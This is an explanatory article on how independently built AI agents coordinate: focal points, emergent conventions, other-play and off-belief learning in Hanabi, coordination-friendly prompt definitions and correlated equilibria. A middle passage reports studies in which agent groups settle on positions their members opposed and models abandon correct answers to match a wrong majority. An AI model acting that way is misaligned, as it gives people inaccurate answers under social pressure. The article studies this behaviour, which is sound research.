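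Most people trying to match chose Florida from a list of Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. The models tended to choose whichever option came first, which works poorly if agents see the list in different orders. When the prompt recommended an option "entirely different from the others", the models almost always chose Ontario, the only one of the five in Canada. They then scored 2.86 under "coordinate", close to the 2.88 people had scored, but a model that chooses Ontario still won't match a person who chooses Florida.

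So a high score among models is no evidence that they will match people. Aharon and colleagues tested this by mixing human answers with answers from GPT-oss-120B. In the "coordinate" condition, adding the model's answers lowered the human score by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. Agents are therefore likely to mismatch more often when they have to predict an engineer's choice than when they only have to predict each other's.

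Having the GPT-oss models reason more, by raising their reasoning setting from low to high, did not reliably improve their results and sometimes made them worse. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then took the first option in the shuffled list. At other times, its reasoning led it away from the obvious choice to one that would suit two supporters of the football club Nottingham Forest. Asked to answer as a person from Nottingham, it often chose 1978, the year Forest won the league, and it chose red from a list of colours because the club plays in red.

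This finding suggests that stronger reasoning won't solve the problem by itself. An extra step of reasoning leads two agents to the same choice only if they both take the same step, and the longer they reason, the more chances they have to diverge. But the finding comes from two models from 2025, and newer ones may reason about a partner in a more disciplined way.

The "culture" prompt did help. It told the model that it was from Nottingham (or Amsterdam) and that its partner was a person from the same city. With this prompt, both families beat people on every measure in the table. On a question about times of the week, the models had split between two answers. With the culture prompt, they nearly all chose Saturday night, as people did, and scored 4.74 out of 5. The prompt also replaced a language-model partner with a human one, so the gain may not come from culture alone. The prompt didn't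 help on the Florida question.

Two other prompts had little effect overall. One advised the model to choose something different from the rest. The other listed the four features and told the model which to try first. This second prompt lowered both families' "coordinate" scores in Nottingham, to 2.05 for Llama and 1.77 for Qwen. Even with a priority order, models can disagree about which option is unique or extreme.

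Aharon and colleagues also asked models to predict where missing hikers were found, using maps of 65 real incidents. Prompts about landmarks and likely routes reduced the average error by only 11 metres. In the 36 incidents where GPT-5.5 judged that the hiker had ended up near a salient feature, the error fell from 2,580 to 2,410 metres. But GPT-5.5 made that judgement with the true location marked on the map, so a rescue team could not have known in advance when the prompts would help.

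### When the agents' interests partly differ

Focal points look more promising in the Bargaining Table, a board game from *Using a Stochastic Agent Model to Optimize Performance*, than in the experiments with the two buildings, where they seemed hopeless once interests diverged at all. Two players, Blue and Yellow, each own one square on a nine-by-nine board scattered with discs of different values. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to Blue or Yellow. If both assign a disc to the same player, that player earns its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value.

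In one game, Blue's square is at row 6, column 2, Yellow's is at row 6, column 9, and a disc worth 3 is at row 8, column 1. If both players assign the disc to Blue, Blue earns 3 and Yellow earns nothing. If both claim it, each loses 0.6. Yellow would like the disc, but does better to concede it if Blue is going to claim it. Because the disc is much closer to Blue's square, it is fairly clear that Yellow should concede.

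Aharon and colleagues had GPT-oss play against recorded choices from university students. The model behaved much like a program that assigns each disc to the nearer player. The totals below are both players' combined payoffs over ten games. A range means the result depended on which side the program or model played.

| Players | Combined payoff |
|---|---|
| Two people | 51.5 |
| A language model and a person | 60.8 to 61.3 |
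| The nearest-player program and a person | 65.6 to 75.7 |
| A program that claims everything and a person | 26.4 to 29.6 |
| Two programs that claim everything | −41.6 |

Two programs that claim every disc each lose a fifth of its value, which implies that the discs on the boards are worth 104 in total. A language model and a person together secured a little under 60% of that total, more than two people did but less than the simple distance rule yielded.

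Model size mattered more here than reasoning effort did. With the ordinary prompt, the human side's average payoff was 18.8 against GPT-oss-20B and 32.0 against GPT-oss-120B, while the model's own payoff hardly changed. Longer reasoning did not reliably improve either side's payoff.

The contrast between the board and the two buildings probably arises because a single famous building favours one player outright, whereas dividing the discs by distance gives each player a share. A designer could apply the same idea to the storage example by letting an obvious feature, such as which agent owns the file, settle each choice. Over many such choices, neither agent would lose every time. The experiment can't confirm that two language models would do this with each other, because the partner's moves always came from people.

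### Learning from repeated play

Agents that meet many times can converge without an obvious choice at the start, because they can remember what worked. Researchers study this with the naming game, in which two agents drawn from a population each propose a name and score if the names match.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the naming game with 24 agents and ten letters to choose from. Each agent remembered its last five encounters, and the prompt didn't mention the larger population. Both agents in a pair gained points if they chose the same letter and lost points if they didn't. The models were Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2023 and 2024. Every population settled on a single letter, and all but the Llama 2 agents did so by the fifteenth round of pairings. Populations of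 200 agents also converged, as did agents choosing among all 26 letters.

In one test with two letters, agents that matched in their first encounter repeated the same letter 99.4% of the time, and agents that failed to match switched 97.3% of the time. When one letter gains a small lead, it produces more matches, so more agents repeat it, until they all use it.

Some letters were more likely to win than others. Given the whole alphabet, the agents chose A from the start, an ordinary focal point. With some pairs of letters, agents showed no preference in their first encounter but began to favour one letter by the third, because they reacted differently to the same history when the two letters were swapped. After one sequence of two failed encounters, an agent chose M with probability 0.848. After the same sequence with M and Q swapped, it chose Q with probability 0.451. The population drifted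 to M. Questioning each agent once beforehand, as the last section recommended, would not have revealed this bias.

Once a population has settled on a convention, it keeps it. Flint Ashery and colleagues tried to overturn one by adding agents that always used the other letter. A large enough minority converted everyone, and a smaller one left the population mixed. The minority had to be larger when the established letter was the one the population tended to favour anyway.

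Trial and error can do more harm in real tasks than in the naming game, where players lose a few points when they fail to match. Two coding agents that failed to match on a storage plan would have to throw away half a migration each time, so they would want to settle the convention first on a task where a failure wastes little work.

### How large a group can agree

Sometimes agents can see what everyone else has chosen, as in a shared code repository. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) studied this case with ten GPT, Claude and Llama models from 2023 and 2024. Each agent began with one of two arbitrary opinions. One at a time, agents saw the full list of the others' opinions and chose again, about ten times each. The prompt contained no instruction to agree and no reward for agreeing. In groups of 50, agents running on Claude 3 Opus or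 GPT-4 Turbo always reached full agreement, while those running on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did.

One formula fits nearly all the models. Let m be the lead of the first opinion, meaning the number of agents holding it minus the number holding the other, divided by the size of the group. The probability that the next agent chooses the first opinion is

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the crowd. If 30 of 50 agents hold the first opinion, m is 0.2. With β = 1, the next agent chooses that opinion with probability 60%, which just reproduces the existing split. With β = 3 the probability is 77%, so the lead grows. Below β = 1 any lead tends to die away.

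Full agreement needs a stronger pull, because a single dissenter breaks it. When everyone else agrees, an agent dissents with probability 1/(e^(2β) + 1), which is 1.8% for β = 2. At that rate, a group of 50 has about one dissenter at a time, and a group of 1,000 has about 18. To keep the expected number below one, β has to exceed roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

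For most of the models, β also fell as the group grew, so each had a size beyond which agreement became very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest group they tried. The version they published in 2026 kept the main result.

The limits may already be out of date. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), a follow-up by a team including all three researchers, measured the majority force of Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini in groups of 20 to 500. The force stayed about the same or rose slightly as the groups grew, so for models like these, agreeing too readily is a bigger concern than failing to agree.

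There is also evidence that agents can converge on a bad choice. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in the follow-up, groups of 50 could settle for long periods on positions their members individually opposed, because early interactions had created a false majority. A few stubborn agents could move a group to a different position, and it stayed there after the researchers removed them. In a separate experiment, models that answered simple visual questions perfectly alone began giving wrong answers once the prompt showed a group that had chosen wrongly. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* describes a similar risk in coding, where agents keep choosing an inefficient function because it is already common in the codebase.

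Agents that meet only in pairs can be drawn to one choice in the same way, and the size of the group affects which choice they settle on. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) returned to the naming game with two words and four models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B. Running thousands of agents directly was impractical, so they measured how likely each model was to choose each word given every possible memory, then used those probabilities to simulate populations.

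Larger populations were more predictable. For one pair of words, GPT-4o populations settled on the same word in 60% of runs with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and 100% with 1,000. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

The agents sometimes settled on the word they had not preferred at first. With another pair, a single Llama agent favoured one word, but populations of six or more moved to the other. Flint and colleagues also found that models with nearly identical initial preferences could reach opposite conventions. Given "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her", while GPT and Llama populations settled on "his". For two of the eleven pairs, large Llama populations never settled on a word.

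Both words earned the same number of points in these games, so a population that reversed its preference lost nothing. It is still unknown whether agents would drift to a plan that was worse. A clear payoff difference might prevent this, but the islanders in Myerson's example stay at the poorer equilibrium out of ordinary self-interest, and following the crowd would only make it harder for them to leave. A trial with three agents also doesn't reliably predict what a hundred will do.

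### When this is enough

A designer can test whether the agents share an obvious choice by asking each of them the real question many times, with the options shuffled, and calculating the chance that an answer from one agent matches an answer from another. This chance was 0.82 for the earlier pair of agents that each chose X nine times in ten. The pooled coordination index is the wrong measure here because it also counts matches among a single agent's own answers. If agent A chooses X in all ten trials and agent B chooses Y in all ten, the pooled index is 180/380, or 0.47, although the two agents never match.

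Whether 0.82 is high enough depends on how much harm a mismatch would do. It is high enough for naming a temporary file, where a failed test reveals the clash within seconds and the agents can try again, but too low for a migration that takes hours and that nobody checks until the end. The estimate holds only for the models, prompts and number of agents in the trial, so upgrading one agent's model is a reason to repeat the trial.

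Some warning signs appear before coordination fails. If two agents choose the same plan for different reasons, they may choose differently on the next question. An agent's confidence that its choice is the natural one is weak evidence that its partner will see it the same way, as the failed light signal in Cat & Dog showed. If a choice leaves one agent even slightly worse off, that is a reason to stop relying on labels. In a large group, a quick consensus is worth checking against what the agents chose when asked alone, because they may only be following each other.

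A designer who controls every prompt has little reason to settle for even a good match rate, since adding one line that names plan X would probably raise it further with almost no effort. Relying on an obvious choice makes most sense when one of the agents belongs to someone else.

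## Giving the agents a shared rule in advance

If two companies don't know what job their agents will share, they can't write "use plan X" into both prompts, but they can still agree on how an agent should choose when several plans would work. Researchers call this problem zero-shot coordination. Developers build their agents separately, and the agents first meet on the real task, without having practised together or exchanged messages. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of self-driving cars from different firms that meet in unfamiliar traffic. The firms can't agree on every manoeuvre beforehand, so they need to agree on a way of training their cars that makes them compatible.

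### Why a good score with a copy can mislead

Agents often learn cooperative games by self-play, in which copies of one agent train together. The copies develop the same conventions, so they score well with each other even if other agents couldn't follow them. Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs, so its scores better predict how well an agent will do with an unfamiliar partner.

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) describes how a benchmark based on the card game Hanabi showed the difference between agents playing with copies of themselves and with each other. Hanabi players see everyone's cards except their own and give a limited number of hints to help each other play cards in the right order. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with the same method, changing only the random starting point and some details of the network. The agents averaged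 23.97 out of 25 with copies of themselves and 2.52 with each other. One agent hinted at a colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play its second card.

A designer can find such clashes by pairing every agent with every other and recording the scores in a grid. *ConventionPlay* (2026), a method for training agents to work with unfamiliar partners, uses such a grid to identify conventions. Agents that follow the same convention score well together, and the grid also shows when one convention scores higher than another.

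### Other-play and the lever game

Suppose two strangers each pull one of ten levers, which have no names or positions that both can see. The pair earns 1 if they pull the same lever and 0 otherwise. They can only choose at random, so they average 0.1.

Now suppose that one of the ten levers is worth 0.9 instead of 1. If both players choose at random among the nine better levers, they match with probability 1/9 and average 0.11. But both can identify the 0.9 lever, because no other lever has that value, and if both pull it they get 0.9 every time. Agents trained by self-play never choose it, because two copies that practise together can always settle on a lever worth 1.

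Other-play is the training rule that Hu and colleagues proposed to find such choices. It relies on the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling the actions and situations that leave the game itself unchanged. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry. Self-play looks for the policy (the agent's strategy) that earns most with a copy. Other-play looks for the policy that earns most on average when a random symmetry shuffles the copy's labels:

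choose π to maximise the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ.

Here π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the policy, φ(π₂) is the second part after relabelling, and J is the pair's expected payoff. Suppose the policy pulls the 0.9 lever with probability p. After shuffling, the partner is equally likely to pull any of the other nine, so the average payoff is

0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9.

The first term covers the case where both pull the 0.9 lever, and the second covers a lucky match among the other nine. The total is 0.11 when p is 0 and reaches its maximum, 0.9, when p is 1.

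Shuffling the colours in Hanabi doesn't change the game. When Hu and colleagues gave each agent its own random shuffle during training, the average cross-play score rose from 2.52 to 15.32, while the self-play score barely changed. Their best agents, which also learned to predict whether each card was playable, reached 22.07 in cross-play.

The benefit also carried over to people in a small trial. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. That self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so even cross-play can overstate how well an agent works with others if all its test partners are very similar to it.

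Other-play doesn't help the agents coordinate in the basic storage choice. Like Harsanyi and Selten's rule, it treats X and Y alike, so the agents choose between them at random. If there were also a slower plan Z that gave each agent 8 when both chose it, other-play would pick Z for the same reason that it picks the 0.9 lever.

### Shuffling the labels does not remove every convention

Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses other-play, the other designer's best response is to use it too. But two designers who both use it can still build incompatible agents. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) shows this with a lever game played over two rounds. Both agents choose at random in the first round. If their choices match, they will match again in the second round if both repeat their choice or both switch to the other lever. But if one repeats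 and the other switches, they will always mismatch. Shuffling the labels can't rule out either habit, because neither depends on what the levers are called.

One of the other-play agents in Hanabi, for example, used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours would not change this convention.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, removed such hidden meanings more directly. Their agent interprets its partner's past moves as if the partner had made them at random, but assumes that both will play well from then on. A hint that a card is green then means only that the card is green. Designers who start from this assumption should all arrive at the same policy, without first listing the game's symmetries. The resulting agents scored 20.92 in Hanabi without conventions, so conventions seem to add only about three points for agents that share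 them. Repeating the procedure, with each new agent interpreting moves as if the previous agent had made them, improved scores with unfamiliar partners.

All of this concerns agents that learn from extensive practice. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) continues that work, and Hayler and colleagues credit it with Hanabi scores above 24. They say the strongest language-model agents score around 15, even with extra software to help with deductions.

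### How language-model agents do without a rule

Hayler and colleagues tested language-model agents on nine small games. The table gives results for code agents, which write a program for both players. In self-play, the two halves of one program play together. In cross-play, half of one model's program plays with half of another's. The prompts explained cross-play and told the agents to aim for a high score in it. The figures in the table are averages over five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast.

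| Game | What the pair has to do | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat & Dog | Signal which animal is there, or pay to reveal it | 9.8 | −0.5 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Play a similar signalling game for ten rounds, seeing the results | 96.3 | 25.5 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions, permuted | The same, with a hidden scrambling of the signals | 73.4 | 51.2 |
| Tiny Hanabi | Signal a card by a move, with one best code | 9.5 | 6.5 |
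| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | The same, with two equally good codes | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it | −184.6 | −146.9 |
| Narrow Tunnel | Swap ends through a gap that fits one | −11.5 | −21.8 |
| Matrix Game | Meet on one of several equally good cells | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Permuted Levers | Match on one of five levers, which each player sees numbered differently | 4.6 | 5.5 |

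The drop is largest in the signalling games. In Cat & Dog, the average cross-play score was lower than the 1 point the first agent can get by ending the game immediately.

To see why signalling is a poor bet, let q be the probability that the partner reads the light as the first agent intends. If the partner guesses, winning or losing the pair 10 points, the signal averages

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10.

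Removing the wall guarantees the pair 5, so signalling is better only if 20q − 10 > 5, or q > 0.75. Without a shared convention, q is about one half and signalling earns 0 on average. A partner that recognised the problem could stop without guessing, but the pair would earn only 0.5.

An agent trained by off-belief learning would learn nothing from the light, so it would remove the wall. A level-1 player from the last section would leave the wall in place if it modeled its partner as a random player. It would expect the partner to guess at random even after seeing the animal, so it would see no point in giving up 5 to reveal it.

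Language models often behave as though the convention already existed. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which gave the light opposite meanings, each treated its own reading as the usual one. Hayler and colleagues told the models that their partner was an identical copy, which should help if a model is consistent about what it treats as natural. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. The rest of the time it turned the light on for either animal, which gave its partner no information. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, had chosen to remove the wall in the original game, but also did so less often when told about the copy.

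The code agents often tried to settle ties by alphabetical order. Some chose "off" for a cat because "cat" comes before "dog" and "off" before "on", and some got the same code by treating off and on as 0 and 1. Others put "on" first and got the opposite code. The result also depends on the language of the prompt, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). In Ad-Hoc Conventions, Gemini sorted the signals alphabetically and matched "circle" to "blue", while Grok followed the order in the prompt and matched "square" to "blue".

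Agents can also agree that one of them must go first but use conflicting rules to decide which one. The tunnel game resembles a real incident in which two Waymo cars met at a narrow passage and each waited for the other. In Claude Opus 4.5's program, the player heading right gives way, while in GPT-5.2's, the player heading right has priority. If Claude's player is heading right, both players wait, and if GPT-5.2's player is heading right, both try to enter and neither can move.

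Self-play can also make agents look worse than they are. In Permuted Levers, Claude's programs scored 2.3 out of 10 in self-play but 9.2 with other programs that Claude had written. One of these programs starts with the lever it sees as number 1 and switches to its partner's lever if that lever has a higher number. When it plays a copy of itself, the two players start on the same lever only one time in five. Otherwise each sees the other's lever as higher, so they swap levers. Each then sees the other on a lower number and stays put for the rest of the game. They stay mismatched because comparing numbers can break a tie only if both players see the same numbers. The program therefore averages 2 out of 10 in self-play, close to the measured 2.3.

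### When wording competes with payoffs

Language models can use descriptions to coordinate, because descriptions contain cues that the payoffs lack. This helped in Tiny Hanabi Fixed, where two codes earn the full 10 points and a safe move earns 8. The agents mostly settled on A for card 1 and C for card 2, so they scored 9.5 in cross-play. Agents that ignore labels would have had to choose the safe move and score 8.

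The original Tiny Hanabi has only one code that always earns 10, and it goes against alphabetical order, with C for card 1 and A for card 2. GPT-5.2 worked this out from the payoffs. Claude Opus 4.5 chose A for card 1 and B for card 2, which it considered natural, although it calculated that this code would average only 9. Each code works well when both partners use it, but if GPT-5.2 plays A to announce card 2, Claude reads it as card 1. The average cross-play score was 6.5, less than the agents would have earned from the safe move.

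Hayler and colleagues built another game to isolate this conflict. One lever paid 1.01, more than any other, and a big red arrow pointed to a different one. Claude chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, whereas Gemini reliably chose the one with the higher payoff. Either rule would have worked if every agent had used it. So a developer who wants agents to follow salient labels also needs to tell them when labels take priority over payoffs.

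### Coordination-friendly definitions

Other-play and off-belief learning are training methods, but most developers who use language models don't train the models themselves. Hayler and colleagues propose a substitute that developers can paste into a prompt, called a coordination-friendly definition. It is a short text of general principles that every developer gives to their agent, whatever the task. It does not say which plan to choose in any particular game.

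Under their hand-written version, the agent should avoid any action that assumes an arbitrary convention. It should check whether a different signalling code would work equally well, and whether two players in the same position could swap roles. In Cat & Dog, "on means cat" fails the check because "on means dog" would work just as well, so the agent should remove the wall instead.

The definition worked very well in that game. Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 played as text agents in all 16 pairings, and every pairing scored exactly 5 with the definition. Without it, the pairings' scores ranged from −1 to 7 and averaged 3.3. Showing the agents examples of good coordination in three other games gave an average of 4.3, with the same range. Each pairing played only five games, so it is uncertain whether the examples helped, but the definition was clearly more reliable.

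Results across the nine games are more mixed. The next table shows how often text agents failed when playing with copies of themselves. A failure is a score at or below a set level, such as 0 in Cat & Dog.

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast, no definition | Grok 4.1 Fast, definition | GPT-5.2, no definition | GPT-5.2, definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat & Dog | 53% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 4% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
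| Ad-Hoc Conventions, permuted | 8% | 4% | 14% | 2% |
| Tiny Hanabi | 23% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 21% | 3% | 20% | 13% |
| Brittle Bridge | 14% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Narrow Tunnel | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Matrix Game | 34% | 3% | 22% | 16% |
| Permuted Levers | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Failures became less common in six games for Grok and five for GPT-5.2. The definition can fail when the players have to take different roles. In Brittle Bridge, it discourages an agent from assuming that it should go first, so two agents can stand at the edge of the bridge, each waiting for the other. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Theory of Scene* that the definition only rejects conventions that could be flipped and offers nothing in their place.

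Code agents benefited less. Their cross-play score rose from −0.5 to 4.5 in Cat & Dog but fell from 9.5 to 7.1 in Tiny Hanabi Fixed. The definition discouraged alphabetical order as arbitrary, even though the agents already shared that convention. This seems to be a flaw in the hand-written check. Every convention is arbitrary, so it would be more useful to check whether the partner is likely to know it.

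A second version comes closer to requiring that. Hayler and colleagues produced it by automated trial and error on the games Cat & Dog and Brittle Bridge. GPT-5.4 proposed changes to a definition, such as adding or rewording a point. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote programs to play the games, and a language model acting as a critic revised them to fit the definition. The programs then played each other. The process kept a definition unless another did at least as well on both games and better on one.

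The winning text is about a third as long as the hand-written one. It tells agents to prefer actions that would be reasonable under several plausible interpretations by the partner, and to avoid actions that depend on the partner inferring one unstated reason. Grok did better with it than with the hand-written text, even when playing as a text agent, a type of agent the search had not used. Gains in cross-play between other models were modest, and neither text helped text agents in a small version of Hanabi.

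### The cost of playing safe

Agents that always avoid unshared conventions may also fail to form useful ones. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, a pair of agents can score a total of 50 by revealing the answer every round. They can score much higher by trying a signal, seeing how the partner responds, and keeping whatever works. Without the definition, Grok averaged 95.8 with a copy of itself and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With it, both scored 50 because they revealed the answer every round.

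The failure rates don't reflect this loss, because a game counts as a failure only at 49.5 or below, and an agent that plays safe for all ten rounds never fails. Hayler and colleagues acknowledge this problem but still prefer excessive caution to relying on brittle conventions. That is reasonable for a single encounter where a mismatch would be very harmful. For Grok paired with Grok, playing safe means giving up almost half the points to avoid a 4% chance of failure.

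There is more reason for caution when the partners are different models. Code agents from different models averaged 25.5 in this game without the definition and 36.2 with it, but the first figure is too uncertain to show a clear gain. A better rule for repeated work might be for agents to play safe in the first round, propose a code during it if that doesn't lower their payoff, and use the code once the partner has responded correctly. Both agents need to know this procedure beforehand, but not the code itself.

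### How much the builders should agree on

A general principle such as a coordination-friendly definition requires the least agreement. The builders have to adopt the same short text and tell each agent that the others have it, but they don't need to know which tasks will come up. The principle works best when one option either is safe whatever the partner does or stands out from the rest. It doesn't settle the basic choice between X and Y.

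A fixed tie-breaking rule settles the choice between equally good plans. For example, the builders could have every agent choose the plan with the lowest number in a shared list. When agents need to do different things, such as take turns in a tunnel, the agent with the lowest identifier could go first. This takes little computation and requires no messages during the task if every agent can already see the identifiers.

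The builders still have to make identifiers unique, visible to everyone and unchanged during the job. They must also specify how to sort them, because sorting as text puts "agent-10" before "agent-9", while sorting by number puts it after. They need to define a tie too. If agent A treats payoffs of 10 and 9.9 as equal and agent B does not, A may follow the list while B takes the plan worth 10. The agent with the lowest identifier will always get priority unless the rule rotates priority among the agents.

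Giving each agent an identifier is not enough to divide the work. Yuan and colleagues had two agents collect eight balls in ten steps, where a ball counted only if exactly one agent chose it. Calling one agent Leader and the other Follower did not help. With the models' randomness set to zero, the agents failed every time, because both chose the same ball, collided and then changed their choices in the same way. *Theory of Scene* prompts each agent to work out whether a target requires the agents to meet or split up, and then to act according to its role. Over the whole benchmark, this raised the success rate to 99.6%, compared with 71.1% when each agent tried to predict the other.

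Agents without identifiers may have no way to break a tie. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), removing the identifiers left all the agents with the same policy, and they failed to coordinate. In *LoopBench* (2025), agents arranged in a ring must choose different colours from their neighbours. The benchmark leaves out simple deterministic rules because they provably fail at this task.

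Identical agents can make their own identifiers if they can exchange one message. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes a method in which each agent draws a random string of bits, shares it, and sorts all the strings by a shared rule. Two agents that each draw 32 bits would get the same string about once in 4.3 billion attempts, in which case they could draw again.

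A full protocol goes further and specifies the messages, their order, the deadlines and what each agent does if a reply never arrives. Aircraft collision-avoidance systems work this way. The builders have to agree on all of it, including which version to use, so it is worth the effort mainly when encounters are frequent or dangerous. A protocol also covers only the situations its builders foresaw.

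A tie-break is enough for the storage agents. The builders may also want a general principle for cases the tie-break doesn't cover, but the two can conflict. An agent that applies the hand-written definition strictly would reject "the lowest number wins" as arbitrary, because "the highest number wins" would have worked just as well. The shared text should therefore exempt conventions the builders have already agreed on.

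## Sending a common signal or private recommendations

A fixed rule such as "the lowest number wins" favours the same plan or the same agent every time. This is harmless if the agents share every loss, but it matters if one of them always does slightly worse under the chosen plan. A common signal lets the choice vary while the agents still all choose the same plan. For example, two storage agents that can both see a job number could use plan X for even numbers and plan Y for odd ones.

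The agents still have to read the signal the same way, which the two models in Cat & Dog failed to do with the light. A message that names the plan, such as "use X", avoids that problem. Duffy, Lai and Lim (2017) point out in *Coordination via correlation* that a signal makes better outcomes possible but also creates more equilibria, which adds to the coordination problem. Both agents ignoring the signal also remains an equilibrium, because an agent gains nothing by reacting to a message its partner ignores.

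A signal can be public, so that every agent sees all of it. It can also be a set of private recommendations, where a program draws a joint plan at random and sends each agent only its own part.

### The obedience condition

A correlated equilibrium is a publicly known lottery over joint plans in which following instructions is every agent's best reply if the others follow theirs. Take one agent. Let σ(a, c) be the probability that the lottery assigns it action a and assigns the others the combination c, and let u(a, c) be its payoff from that outcome. The lottery is a correlated equilibrium if, for every agent, every instruction a and every alternative action b,

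Σ σ(a, c) × u(a, c) ≥ Σ σ(a, c) × u(b, c),

where both sums run over all the combinations c that the others might play. The left side is what the agent earns by obeying instruction a, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The right side is what it would earn by choosing b whenever it receives a. Each instruction needs its own inequality because an agent can infer something about the others' instructions from its own.

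Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that a lottery that draws each agent's action independently is a correlated equilibrium exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium. The wider definition therefore adds only correlation between the agents' actions.

A designer who knows the payoffs can find the best such lottery with a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to limits that are also weighted sums. The unknowns are the probabilities of the joint plans, which must be at least zero, add up to 1 and satisfy the obedience inequalities. The designer might maximise the agents' total expected payoff. With two agents and two actions each, the program has four probabilities and four obedience inequalities. With ten agents and four actions each, it has only 120 inequalities but more than a million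 probabilities, so the method suits small groups unless the game has some structure that reduces the number of probabilities.

Each agent must know both the lottery and its own instructions, or it can't judge whether to obey. Aumann argued in 1987 that rational agents who share a prior will always play some correlated equilibrium. Faruk Gul later objected that nothing guarantees a shared prior, and separately built agents face this problem. *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010) points to a practical solution, in which a neutral party announces the lottery to everyone before drawing from it.

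### With a common payoff, a lottery only helps the agents agree

Suppose that every agent receives the same payoff u(s) from joint plan s, and let s* be a plan with the highest payoff. If a lottery chooses plan s with probability σ(s), its average payoff is

Σ σ(s) × u(s) ≤ Σ σ(s) × u(s*) = u(s*),

because no plan pays more than s* and the probabilities add up to 1. So no lottery beats the best single plan. That plan is also an equilibrium, since an agent that abandoned it alone could only reach a joint plan that pays the same or less.

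The storage agents get 10 with a shared coin, and they also get 10 with the instruction "use X". The shared coin seems valuable only when compared with two separate coins, which yield 5. Garrido-Merchán likewise says that the remaining difficulty in common-payoff games is getting the agents to select the same best plan, and that a signal can help them do that.

The proof still holds if each agent makes private observations, because s can stand for a combination of full strategies, such as "X if my speed test passes, otherwise Y". But it assumes that the signal carries no information about the job. A signal that reveals a test result can raise the payoff, and so can a mediator that first receives the agents' reports.

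A designer whose agents share one payoff therefore has little use for a random signal when a line in both prompts could tell them which option to choose. A signal sent while the agents are running is more useful if the options don't exist when the designer writes the prompts, for example when the agents must pick one of several files they have just created. Even then, the message can name a file that wasn't chosen at random.

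### Splitting a private cost

A lottery becomes more useful when the agents want to match but prefer different plans. *Position* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) argues that a mediator should influence how companies design their agents. In its example, two companies must each choose one of two message formats for their negotiating agents. Company 1 has a powerful model and prefers free-form language. Company 2 runs a weaker model, pays more to process text and prefers a structured format. The first number in each cell is company 1's payoff.

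| | Company 2 chooses language | Company 2 chooses structured |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 chooses language | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |
| Company 1 chooses structured | −2, −2 | 3, 5 |

Either match gives the companies 8 in total, but one company gets more than the other. In another equilibrium, they choose independently at random. If company 1 chooses language with probability p, company 2 averages 3p − 2(1 − p) from language and −2p + 5(1 − p) from the structured format. The two averages are equal at p = 7/12. By the same reasoning, company 2 chooses language with probability 5/12. The companies then match slightly less than half the time and average 11/12 each, or 11/6 in total.

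A public coin lets the companies get the full 8 every time and split it equally on average. Both use language on heads and the structured format on tails. Company 1 gets 5 and company 2 gets 3 on heads, and these payoffs are reversed on tails, so each averages 4. Neither has a reason to disobey the coin, because a company that switched alone would get −2.

The coin makes the arrangement fairer, but the total is no higher than if the companies had always used language. Fairness can decide whether a company accepts the arrangement. If the companies will work together on many jobs, they could instead alternate formats, which gives the same average and makes the split easy to check.

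### Advice that has to stay private

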